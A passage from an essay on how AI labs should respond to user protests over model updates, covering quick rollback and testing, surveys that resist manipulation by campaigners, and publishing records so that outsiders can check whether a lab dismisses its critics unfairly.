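A lab can follow these nine steps even if its product changes every few weeks, because most of them can overlap and the most urgent ones are fast. The invented lab could record and sort its complaints on Wednesday, reverse the update that evening, test the fault on Thursday and finish the survey the following week. Only the permanent decision has to wait for the survey. For a small change that is easy to undo, such as how often the model uses emoji, a lab could skip the survey and offer a setting.

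The objection is stronger when a fault takes more than a week to confirm, as the Claude Code deletion bug did. Users shouldn't have to wait that long without hearing from the lab, so it should publish what it has and hasn't been able to reproduce, and suggest a workaround if there is one.

People can also exploit the criteria a lab publishes, though some criteria are easier to exploit than others. If a lab promises to reverse a change after 100,000 signatures, campaigners will collect that many. A threshold based on usage is also easy to manipulate, because supporters can open an old model every day without needing it. Random surveys are much harder to manipulate. Campaigners can try to persuade other users, but a lab has no reason to object to that.

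Publishing the standard for faults carries little risk, because someone who works hard to produce an example that fails on the new version and succeeds on the old one is helping the lab find faults. People could run a request hundreds of times and post only the worst answer, so testers need to run each reported request repeatedly on both versions. The lab can keep secret how it detects fake accounts, since publishing that would mostly help the people who run them.

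### When a company calls its critics unrepresentative

The most serious danger is that a lab will learn to dismiss every protest as unrepresentative. Protests often are unrepresentative, but that only undermines claims about how many users want something. The lab would still have no answer for a person who has shown that the model deletes files, or for a subscriber who paid for a feature that the lab removed without notice.

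A lab that calls its critics unrepresentative should also publish a better estimate of what users think, including whom it asked, how many replied and how the question was worded. Without one, it doesn't know that the critics are in the minority. It should apply the same standard to praise, because people who click thumbs-up choose to respond just as protesters do. A company that ignores an angry thread but advertises its approval ratings is counting only the responses it likes.

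A company that writes the survey, holds the data and makes the decision can abuse any procedure, but a public record would make abuse easier to spot. If a lab listed every large protest, the claims it tested and the outcome, readers could see whether it ever concluded that its critics were right. A lab that rejected the main complaint in all twenty of its disputes might have been right each time, but it would struggle to convince anyone of that without letting an outsider check.
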